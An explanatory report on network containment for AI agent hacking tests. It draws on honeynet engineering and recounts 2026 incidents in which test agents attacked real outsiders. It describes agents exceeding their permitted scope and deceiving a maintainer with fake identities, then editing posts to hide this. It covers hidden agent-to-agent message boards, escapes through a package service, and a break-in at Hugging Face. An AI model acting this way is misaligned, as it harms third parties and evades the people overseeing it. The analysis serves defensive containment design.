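# Network containment for AI agent evaluations: what honeynet engineering teaches

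## Honeynets, AI agent evaluations and the containment problem they share

Network containment is the practice of letting a program or a person do possibly harmful things inside a computer network without affecting anyone outside it. Organisations that test AI systems for hacking skill need it because they have to give the system something to hack and the tools to do it. Security researchers faced the same problem from about 2000, when they ran networks that they wanted criminals to break into so that they could watch them at work. They had to stop the criminals from using those machines to attack other people. The researchers published detailed accounts of the controls they built, and many of those controls could be used for an AI agent with little change. But the two situations differ in ways that affect how useful the controls are.

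### Honeypots and honeynets

A honeypot is a computer that researchers set up to be attacked so that they can study the attack. It has no other use. The Honeynet Project, the group that did most to develop the method, pointed out in slides for the 2003 Black Hat security conference that anything going to or from the machine is therefore probably a probe, an attack or a break-in. Researchers have hardly any ordinary logs to search through, whereas a company's security staff have to pick the hostile entries out of gigabytes of them.

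The idea predates the Project. InformIT's *Honeynet Project: What a Honeynet Is*, a chapter from the group's own book, credits early papers by Cliff Stoll and other security specialists. A honeynet extends the idea to a whole network of honeypots behind a gateway. All traffic must pass through this single device, which records and restrains what intruders do. The machines are real and run real software, whereas simpler honeypots only imitate a service. The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy: Honeynets* (2005) says an owner could include databases, an online shop and Cisco routers, and compares the result to a fishbowl.

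Schneier (2001), in *In War Against Cyberspace Intruders, Knowledge Is Power*, described the Project as 30 researchers from universities and industry who did the work because most security experts, including people who designed protective products, knew little about attackers' tools, tactics and motives. Groups in other countries soon joined. One of them, in Brazil, switched on its honeynet in March 2002. Steding-Jessen, Hoepers and Montes, in *Honeynets Applied to the CSIRT Scenario*, reported that it recorded worms, intruders installing tools for flooding other people's servers, and one case of credit card fraud. When an attack came from a machine that itself looked compromised, the researchers wrote to its administrators, who in most cases had not known about the compromise.

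An intruder inside a honeypot soon wants to connect to the outside world to download tools, join a chat channel or send mail. If the researchers block all of that, they learn little beyond how the intruder got in. If they allow all of it, the intruder can attack a stranger from the researchers' machine. The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy: GenII Honeynets* (2005) states that "The more you allow the attacker to do, the more you can learn," but the potential harm also grows.

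The Project calls keeping a compromised honeypot from harming other systems "data control". It ranked data control above data capture, the recording of the intruder's activity, even though recording was the reason for having a honeynet. It also conceded that controls can reduce the risk but never remove it, and left each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. This is a weakness in the doctrine, because much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

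Researchers who study malicious software ran into the same dilemma. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes a "farm" of machines that had been running live malware for six years. Much of it belonged to botnets, networks of infected computers that take orders from a remote operator. A specimen in full isolation cannot fetch its orders, so it does almost nothing worth measuring. A specimen with free access to the internet may send spam, commit advertising fraud or join an attack on somebody's server, leaving outsiders to clean up. Botlab's researchers, who studied spam-sending botnets, gave up on finding a balance and stopped analysing new specimens. They reasoned that even a harmless-looking message to a botnet could set off harmful traffic from other infected machines.

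### Agentic evaluations

An agentic evaluation is a test in which an AI model works over many steps with tools such as a command line, code execution or a browser. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), by the British government body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how evaluators build one. They surround the model with software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools, prompts it for the next step and helps it recover from errors. The model's commands run in a sandbox, which is an isolated machine or container. Many of the tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent passes if it finds a piece of data, the flag, hidden in a target computer system.

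For longer tasks, evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attack and defence. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The agent must progress from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, a chain of 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The range was easier than many real networks, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved one of the harder ranges that soon followed, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run.

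Evaluators run such tests to find the upper limit of what a model can do, because a determined attacker would try to reach that limit too. They have therefore switched off the developers' misuse filters, which block dangerous requests in the public versions of a model. With the filters on, a failed attack might show only that the filters work. For the same reason, AISI connected its agents to the open internet. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that a human attacker has internet access and that an agent needs to download tools. Both choices had been common practice among evaluators. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) treats testing with reduced or disabled safeguards as a recognised, higher-risk category of work.

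Practice has changed since July 2026, when agents in an AISI test used their internet access against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened access before resuming most of its work. OpenAI went further in one respect by building offline environments for training and evaluating its frontier models, as described in its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026).

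### How traffic leaves a network

Computers exchange data in small packets. Each packet carries the addresses of its sender and destination, which are numbers that identify machines on the network. A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine. Web servers usually listen on port 80, or on 443 for encrypted traffic, and one common file-transfer service uses port 21. Intruders probed ports 80 and 21 most on the Brazilian honeynet. A connection is an exchange that one machine opens with another and both track until it closes. Web browsing and remote login mostly use TCP, a protocol that works through connections. UDP, the main alternative, sends packets without opening a connection first.

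People and programs usually use domain names, such as example.com, rather than addresses. Before connecting, the computer sends a name server a request for the matching address, and this request is itself outgoing traffic. Many websites can share an address, and a website can move to a new one, so a rule that blocks an address and a rule that blocks a name may stop different traffic.

A proxy is a machine that passes traffic along for another machine, so the destination sees the proxy's address instead of the original sender's. Defenders force all web requests through a proxy that inspects them. Attackers use proxies to hide where their traffic comes from, and the Brazilian researchers saw constant scanning for badly configured proxies that would relay anybody's traffic.

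Encryption in transit scrambles the contents of a connection between its two ends. A device in the middle can still see which addresses are communicating, when, and how much they send, but it cannot read the contents unless it holds the keys or takes part in the connection. Honeynet operators faced this problem early. Every backdoor that intruders installed on the Brazilian honeynet used encryption, so Steding-Jessen and colleagues could not read those sessions from network traffic and relied instead on a modified command shell on the honeypots.

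A firewall can allow all traffic except what its rules forbid, or it can block all traffic except what its rules expressly permit, an approach called default deny. The list of permitted destinations or request types is an allowlist. Kreibich and colleagues began with default deny for each new malware specimen, watched what it tried to send, and then permitted only traffic they understood, as narrowly as they could. They might allow requests for web pages whose addresses matched one pattern and refuse all other web traffic, because the same malware could use the web to receive instructions and to attack databases.

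### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

A honeynet and a cyber test of an AI agent have much the same layout. In both, a person or program attacks machines inside a network so that the operators can see what the attack looks like and how far it gets. The operators control the boundary between the network and the internet. Anything that crosses it may reach a third party, a person or organisation outside the test that has not agreed to take part.

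Responsibility for harm differs between honeynets and AI agent evaluations. A honeynet's intruder comes from outside and already has other machines to attack from. The Brazilian researchers found that most of their intruders, even the Brazilian ones, launched attacks from computers outside Brazil. These intruders wanted the honeypots mainly as chat relays, stepping stones and launch points for further attacks. An intruder who finds a honeypot useless can go back to using other machines. Containment therefore removes only the harm the honeynet adds, and an operator who lets a few connections out each day can argue that this added harm is small.

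An evaluator cannot argue this. The evaluator started the agent, gave it a goal and supplied the machine, and there would have been no attack without the test, so all of the harm is the evaluator's doing. (A malware farm falls in between, since its operators often infect their own machines on purpose, but with programs that criminals have already released.) So a leak that was tolerable in a honeynet may be intolerable in an evaluation, and evaluators should not copy a honeynet's settings without asking how much harm those settings were meant to allow.

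Evaluators have more control over an agent than honeynet operators have over an intruder. They can pause the agent, end its run or change its task, whereas an intruder disconnected from a honeynet can go on to attack other systems. But outbound connections are harder for evaluators to interpret. Almost any outbound connection from a honeynet is a sign of trouble, while an agent with permission to download tools routinely makes harmless ones. Evaluators can remove much of this ambiguity by hosting the tools inside the network, so that the agent has no legitimate need to connect outside it.

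The opponents also differ in skill. The Honeynet Project says its honeynets mostly caught worms and "script kiddies", unskilled attackers running other people's tools, and very few captured anything advanced. The good record of honeynet controls is therefore largely a record against weak opponents. Kreibich and colleagues assumed that malware could not break out of the virtual machine it ran in. That assumption looks unsafe for current agents, because in 2026 OpenAI's red-teaming agents (agents it set to attack its own defences) found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

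A honeynet also has to hide its data control from the intruder, which is hard because an intruder can discover a connection limit by opening connections until they fail. An evaluator does not need to hide the limits, and can state in the agent's instructions what the network blocks and which people and systems are out of bounds. AISI had given no specific instruction of this kind before the July incident because it thought models with alignment training did not need one.

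Evaluators should give such instructions because they take almost no effort, but they are no substitute for a barrier. The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) supports this warning. In simulated replications of the AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people.

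### Three aims of containment

Kreibich and colleagues say precise containment has to balance three aims: permit the outside interaction that realism requires, contain any malicious activity, and make the malware's outside access appear unrestricted. They included the third aim because malware often checks whether it is running in a virtual machine and stops operating normally if it finds signs of one. It may also change its behaviour when its connections start to fail.

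An AI evaluation needs to contain harmful activity without relying on the agent's good conduct. AISI (2026), in its account of the alignment failures behind the July incident, also concludes that the environment must prevent harm by agents "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

How much outside interaction an evaluation needs depends on what it tests. In a range such as The Last Ones, all the targets are inside the range. If the agent needs the internet only to fetch software, the evaluator can supply a copy or permit downloads from a few named sources, and lose little. A test of what an attacker could do with full internet access is harder to contain, because an allowlist removes part of what the test is meant to measure.

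Deception is less necessary for agent evaluations than it was for malware. An agent in a capability test should try its best at its task, and knowing that some routes are closed need not stop it from trying the others. Deception matters more when testing how an agent behaves when it believes the consequences are real, since an agent that sees through the setting may act differently. But an open internet connection does not reliably produce that belief. In the July incident, Mythos 5 was targeting real people on the real internet, yet it often reasoned, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid, that those people were part of the simulation.

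## How test agents reached outside systems in 2026, and who answers for it

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that AI agents in hacking tests had attacked people and systems outside the test. The agents reached outside systems in three ways. AISI had given its agents open internet access on purpose. Irregular, a company that builds and runs cyber tests for AI developers, had left open a connection that it and its customers believed was closed. OpenAI's sandboxes could not contact the internet directly, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software, and the agents broke through that service.

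These failures need different remedies. A stricter network rule would probably have stopped the AISI agents. Irregular had planned a strict rule and needed to check that it worked. OpenAI had a strict rule with an exception, which its agents used to get out.

### Access open by design: AISI

To compare an existing cyber range with a new one, AISI ran seven models across the two, for a total of 122 runs. Of these, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag (OpenAI, 2026).

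Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not sanctioned. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5, in what Anthropic counts as nine runs, and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no known breaches in 44 runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. That rate is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent and the runs influenced one another. One agent posted public offers to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

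That effort was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software to harm whoever installs it. Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

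GPT-5.6 Sol did less. It reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, tried to get around account and request limits, and registered with outside network providers. It also made a server containing attack code accessible from the internet. OpenAI says the setup did not work and that there is no evidence that any outside machine contacted the server.

The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them, so none of this was a sandbox escape. But this kind of sandbox protects the evaluator, who must also control outgoing traffic to protect everyone else. Honeynet builders called this task data control. AISI used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations but had not built them into its cyber ranges.

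AISI says the agent acted as it did to complete its task, and lists several things that contributed:

- The agent was persistent and kept looking for routes its operators had not intended. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone.
- The task was hard, and in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope.
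- Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.
- AISI had not told the agents to keep off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people.

The misconfigured prompts cannot fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted the same way when they had all the information they needed to solve the task as intended. OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. It did not include any rules on how to use the internet. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, notes in its summary of AISI's technical report that the disabled safeguards were another possible factor.

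AISI also admits an error of judgment that was not specific to this test. It had accepted the risk of open access when models were weaker and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as they improved. The problem probably extends beyond one model. When Järviniemi and colleagues replicated the test in simulation, Mythos 5 stood out, but they found similar results in models from other developers.

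### Access open by mistake: Irregular

AI developers hire Irregular to test unreleased models, and it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The name Irregular's engineers invented for the company matched a real website, though they had believed it matched nothing real.

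The agents also had the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs they attacked it. In a handful of runs they targeted the real site, which they could reach because somebody had left internet access on in their environment. Models from more than one developer did this. OpenAI reports that one of its models, which had been told it had no internet access, exploited a basic weakness in the site and found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular says the site lacked several common protections and that most leading models found it easy to break into, so the incident is weak evidence of how capable any of them is.

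After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found the same problem. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The review had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found nothing else as severe. In all four incidents, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The table draws on the assessment Anthropic published in September.

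| Model | Why it left the simulated target | What it took the real systems to be | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with a nearly identical name | A real company taking part in the exercise | It downloaded user records and deleted a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It read that the fictional company's staff installed a software package that did not yet exist, and decided to publish a malicious one under that name | Parts of a simulated internet | 15 outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database |
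| An internal research model | The test environment shut its target down after 24 hours | Parts of a replica internet, including targets meant for other contestants | It broke into unrelated systems, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It disabled its own target by accident, and the command for giving up did not work | Machines belonging to the exercise | It took administrator control of a system and read one person's personal information |

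Anthropic changed its mind about what these cases show. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models misunderstood their situation and kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now also blames the models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and their willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

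The evidence for the later view is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model each output it had received during the incident, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from points in the transcript after adding stronger signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged more often that its target might be real, but attacked about as often. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

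Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission, because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. When the researchers added proof that the business was genuine, the model still acted against the site in about two thirds of reruns. When they added a banner to the site saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading pages. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

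The internal research model did stop by itself, on recognising the name of a real company, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign. In reruns from the same point it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It may simply have been lucky. (Given a clear way to abandon the test without penalty, it gave up every time soon after losing its target, which suggests that a working exit would have prevented the incident.)

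Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments have limits. Reruns often start from transcripts in which the model has already misbehaved, and another AI model grades most of the results. But the experiments show that evaluators cannot rely on the agent to notice that it has left the test. Telling the agent that it is offline when it isn't may make things worse, because the agent then has a reason to treat whatever it finds as fake.

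Both companies stress that the incidents were rare. Irregular reports them in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first count was six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But developers run a great many of these tests. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, an organisation that makes 100,000 runs should expect about five incidents.

A supplier's mistake can also reach several customers at once. Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario, but Anthropic's incidents occurred in different scenarios from the same supplier, so the open connection was evidently a wider problem than one unlucky name. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain, and mentions in passing that a Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)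 acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and there was no backup when that layer failed.

### A permitted channel that gave way: OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had more protection. It ran each test in its own sandbox and controlled the sandbox's network access separately. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, an internal service that stored software packages and could fetch new ones from the internet. This service connected the agents indirectly to the internet.

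Agents had been misusing this arrangement for two months before the main incident. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the misuse to 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent looked for a way through the package service and failed. A few days later, another agent left a note on the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

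By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden access. In late June agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym took administrator control of the service. Staff who investigated an alert on 27 June linked it to the test and advised that there was no need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it crashed. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

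A day later, agents had invented a new way to leave one another messages. On 9 July one of them tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service, which was an exception to the block on direct traffic, by using flaws that OpenAI had not known about.

Once outside, the agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold material relevant to their tests. They found login credentials that users had exposed publicly and combined them with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from running code on one machine to controlling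 parts of several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

The agents also used an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, to store stolen credentials and attack tools. They took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and launched part of the attack from it. Modal says its platform remained secure. TechSpot reports compromised accounts at four other online services.

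OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI arranged for the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face as a by-product of trying to solve their tests.

The case also shows that the advice to host software inside the network falls short if the server fetches new packages on request. Such a server is connected to the internet, so an agent that takes control of it can reach the internet too. A fixed copy of the packages, with no route to the outside, would not have given OpenAI's agents this way out.

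### Outside actions that involved little or no hacking

Agents can affect outsiders through simpler actions than the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

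*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) describes cases in which one model sent the police a false tip and others filed visa forms. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins. That seems right, though a false report can still waste police time. The form submissions are a problem for containment design because submitting a form is a normal use of a website, so a device that looks for attacks would not flag it.

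### Actual harm and near misses

Hugging Face suffered the most serious known damage. Agents took its private code and data and obtained credentials to its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system. In the Irregular tests, Opus 4.7 gained access to several hundred rows of one company's live data, and the deleted account shows that the damage went beyond reading data. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

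"No harm" here means that no attack succeeded. The project's maintainer still had to deal with a campaign of deception by fake people, and GitHub had to help clean up what the agents left behind. AISI says that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances, and that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. An alert person stopped the agent, but the next maintainer might be tired or in a hurry.

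If the AISI attack had succeeded, it could have done more damage than any of the actual incidents, because it would have reached everyone who installed the project's software. Mythos 5 came closer to that in Anthropic's test. Its malicious package stayed on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies scanning new uploads for malware. If the agent had chosen a name that ordinary developers were likely to install, the victims could have been those developers. OpenAI had a near miss on its internal systems, where an agent replaced a trusted piece of test software in the package service with its own version. OpenAI found no sign that any other system ran it.

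The harm that followed is a poor basis for ranking the three arrangements. The best-protected environment led to the worst damage, but OpenAI's agents also pooled what they learned on the message board, and most of the activity came from a model trained for persistence. AISI left outside access open for a few days and was lucky in the people its agent met.

The count of incidents is also probably too low. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it disclosed in July, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's first search also missed a case. A lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that an evaluator's agents have stayed inside the test environment.

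Nearly all of this evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests, and Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. The Hugging Face case counts against that suspicion, because Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The two companies made the connection by comparing stolen credentials that each had found separately.

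### Who is liable

Honeypot operators worried about a similar question twenty years earlier. If an intruder used a honeypot to attack a stranger, the stranger would trace the attack to the operator's address and might sue for negligence. The operator had deliberately left a machine where criminals would take it over, and could foresee what they would do with it. The operator had two main defenses. One was that a criminal had freely chosen to attack, which courts often treat as breaking the link between someone's carelessness and the damage. The other was that the operator had taken reasonable care. A gateway with connection limits and good records was useful evidence of that care in court, and it also protected strangers.

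An evaluator can argue only that it took reasonable care. The law does not treat an AI agent as a person, so the evaluator cannot blame an intervening criminal for the harm to the victim.

Criminal law is hard to apply to these cases. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intends to gain access and knows that the access is unauthorised. The evaluators intended their agents to hack only machines they had permission to attack. No employee of AISI, Irregular, Anthropic or OpenAI is known to have wanted an agent to enter a stranger's system. Carelessness about containment is not enough, because even the parts of these statutes that cover reckless damage first require intentional access or a knowingly unauthorised act. An operator who discovered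 that agents were attacking outsiders and let them continue would be in a weaker position, because a prosecutor could then argue that the operator knew the access was unauthorised.

Victims can bring civil claims under the American statute, but they too must show a violation, and the statute rules out claims for negligent design of software. They could instead sue for ordinary negligence, which requires no intent, but courts in both countries are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. A company that has paid to investigate a break-in and replace its passwords may have suffered no other kind of loss. Being part of government would not by itself protect AISI from a claim in Britain, since the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the state for the negligence of its staff.

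The Irregular cases also raise the question of how to divide the blame. Irregular built the environment and chose the unlucky name. Anthropic supplied models without their usual safeguards and told them they were offline without checking. In its July account, Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible for engineers, who want every party to fix whatever it can, but a court would ask what each company had agreed to do and which of them was in a position to find the open connection. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions more clearly with its customers, which should make those questions easier to answer in future cases.

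Both sides of an argument about whether OpenAI took reasonable care could draw on its published account of the Hugging Face attack. In OpenAI's favour, it had isolated the sandboxes and fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and the agents then used flaws that were new to both OpenAI and the service's maker. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and points out that it never intended the agents' actions.

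Agents had already reached the internet through the same service in May and taken control of it in June. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after confirming the June compromise. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. If a court described the danger broadly, as the risk that agents that had repeatedly broken through this service would do so again, a claimant would not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted the exact flaw. The events of May and June look like fair warning of that broader danger.

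Now that the disclosures are public, other evaluators involved in any later incident will also find it much harder to argue that open internet access was normal practice and that nobody expected a test agent to attack strangers. An organisation could make that argument before July 2026.

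## The gateway that all outbound traffic must pass

Evaluators can control outgoing traffic only if they know every route it can take. Honeynet builders made this easier by giving the network a single route to the outside and putting most of their controls there. The same design suits AI agents, but it works only if the network has no other connection to the outside.

### How a honeywall works

The honeywall that the Honeynet Project described in 2005 is an ordinary PC running a stripped-down, secured installation of Linux. It has three network interfaces. One connects to the honeypots, and another to the organisation's own network and, through that, to the internet. The third connects to a separate network that only the administrators use, to change settings and copy logs off the machine.

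Most gateways are routers, but the honeywall is a bridge, so an intruder who looks around from a honeypot finds no sign of it. A router has an address on each network it joins, and other machines send their outgoing packets to that address. It also lowers a counter in every packet by one, which an intruder can use to work out how many routers lie along a path. A bridge joins two stretches of cable into one network and copies traffic between them without changing the counter. The honeywall's two traffic interfaces have no IP address, and the honeypots never see a hardware address belonging to it.

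A packet leaving a honeypot passes through the honeywall in four steps:

1. The packet arrives at the internal interface, where a separate program records a copy. (The external interface also carries the organisation's other traffic, which would clutter the records.)
2. The firewall logs any new connection and counts it. If the honeypot has used up its allowance, the firewall blocks the connection.
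3. The firewall hands the packet to an inline filter, which looks for known attacks and drops the packet, alters it or hands it back.
4. The firewall sends the packet out through the external interface.

The missing address also makes the honeywall hard to attack. An intruder cannot log in to it or probe it for weak services, because the only interface with an address is on the management network. But the firewall and the filter still have to read packets that the intruder wrote, and a flaw in either program could let the intruder take control of the machine with a carefully built packet. A capable agent might find such a flaw, though the unskilled intruders that honeynets mostly caught were unlikely to.

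Evaluators have less need to hide the gateway, and hiding a test environment from a capable agent is difficult anyway. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (2026) describes an open-source agent, OpenClaw, running in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. The bridge design is still worth copying because it protects the gateway.

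Honeypots behind a honeywall usually share a network with an organisation's working machines, but evaluators should not copy this arrangement for agents. The honeywall's bridge makes the sharing possible, and the Project saw it as an advantage because it could then study attackers inside the organisation. Those working machines would be the first things an agent could reach if it got past such a gateway.

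### The written requirements

The Project also wrote down what data control had to do in any honeynet, whatever equipment the owner used. O’Reilly's *Honeypots* lists these requirements:

- Data control must work both automatically and by hand.
- It must have at least two layers, to protect against failure.
- It must keep the state of all inbound and outbound connections.
- It must be able to control any unauthorised activity, which the administrator's policy defines.
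- The administrator must be able to change it at any time.
- Attackers must find it as difficult as possible to detect.
- There must be at least two methods of alerting.

Keeping state means the gateway records which connections are open and which machine opened them. A firewall without this record checks each packet on its own, so it can treat an unrequested packet as the reply to an earlier request. In an evaluation, staff can use the same record to trace an outside connection to the run that made it.

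The honeywall has two layers, a connection limit and an inline filter. They work in different ways, so the limit still applies to an attack that the filter does not recognise. But both run on one computer and depend on one firewall program, so anyone who took over that computer, or made a bad enough mistake in its settings, could disable both. The requirement would be stronger if it specified layers that fail independently.

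The Project told operators not to rely on outbound connections as their only warning, because an intruder may take over a honeypot and never try to connect outwards. An alarm based on outbound connections would also have missed the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another on the package service, since the agents were allowed to use that service.

Being able to change the rules at any time helps in an emergency, but it also means the rules in force during a test may differ from the ones somebody checked a month earlier. That is a good reason to check them again before each run.

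### Failing closed

A control fails closed if its breakdown stops traffic, and fails open if its breakdown lets traffic through. The honeywall's filter fails closed because the firewall queues each packet and lets it continue only after the filter has inspected and returned it. If the filter crashes, or nobody has started it, no packet passes. The Honeynet Project told its readers that this was a safety feature, not a bug.

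Companies sometimes prefer their filters to fail open, because a blocked network stops the business. Failing closed does much less harm in an evaluation, because the evaluator loses only some test runs, which can usually be repeated.

A filter that is working can still let traffic out if its rules are wrong. Agents in Irregular's tests reached the real internet because somebody had left the connection open; no program had to crash. GQ, a malware farm, had a safeguard against this kind of mistake. Cui, Paxson and Weaver (2006) describe an early version with a separate "safety" filter on outbound traffic in case any other part failed. Its rules were looser but simpler than those of the main containment system, and it worked independently, so an error in the main system should not have harmed outsiders.

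In the later version of GQ, the safety filter limited how fast the farm could open connections, both overall and to any one destination. These limits would be too loose for an agent that can break into a server with one connection. An evaluator could keep the safety filter but make it stricter, for example by using a second device that blocks everything except connections to a short, fixed list of internal services.

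Every route out of the sandbox must also fail closed. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that after a sandbox's proxy failed, an internal OpenAI model wrote its own network code and probed cloud services in search of the internet. A broken proxy closes only the route through the proxy, so the network underneath needs its own block.

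### GQ separated the decision from its enforcement

GQ put a gateway between the internet and two internal networks, one for the infected machines and one for managing the farm. Kreibich and colleagues gave each infected machine its own virtual network, or VLAN. Traffic on each VLAN carries a numbered label, and switches keep traffic with different labels apart as though it ran on separate cables. Two infected machines could exchange traffic only if the gateway allowed it.

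The gateway sent each new connection to another machine, the containment server, along with a short message that gave the VLAN number and the addresses and ports at both ends. The containment server used the VLAN number to find the policy for the machine on that VLAN and sent back a verdict. The verdict could be to forward the connection, slow it down, drop it, send it to a different target, reflect it to an internal machine or rewrite its contents. The gateway then enforced the verdict by itself, except that rewritten traffic had to keep passing through the containment server.

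In the first version of GQ, the gateway's packet-forwarding code also contained a fixed nine-step policy, which was difficult to change and required researchers to take the system down. After they separated the policy from the forwarding code, the gateway's code rarely needed to change, and a researcher could write a policy for a new specimen without touching it. Every policy started from one that denied all traffic, so GQ blocked any kind of traffic that whoever wrote the policy forgot about.

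A single four-core computer was the gateway for six years. By the end it was handling five or six experiments at once, each with up to about a dozen infected machines. AI evaluations are often much larger. VLAN numbers allow at most 4,096 separate machines on one network, and some switches support fewer. An evaluator running many thousands of sandboxes at once would therefore need several such networks or another way to separate the sandboxes.

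Separate virtual networks would stop agents from contacting one another directly, but they would not have prevented OpenAI's message board, which the agents built on a service they could all use. Evaluators who want independent runs therefore have to separate the services as well as the sandboxes.

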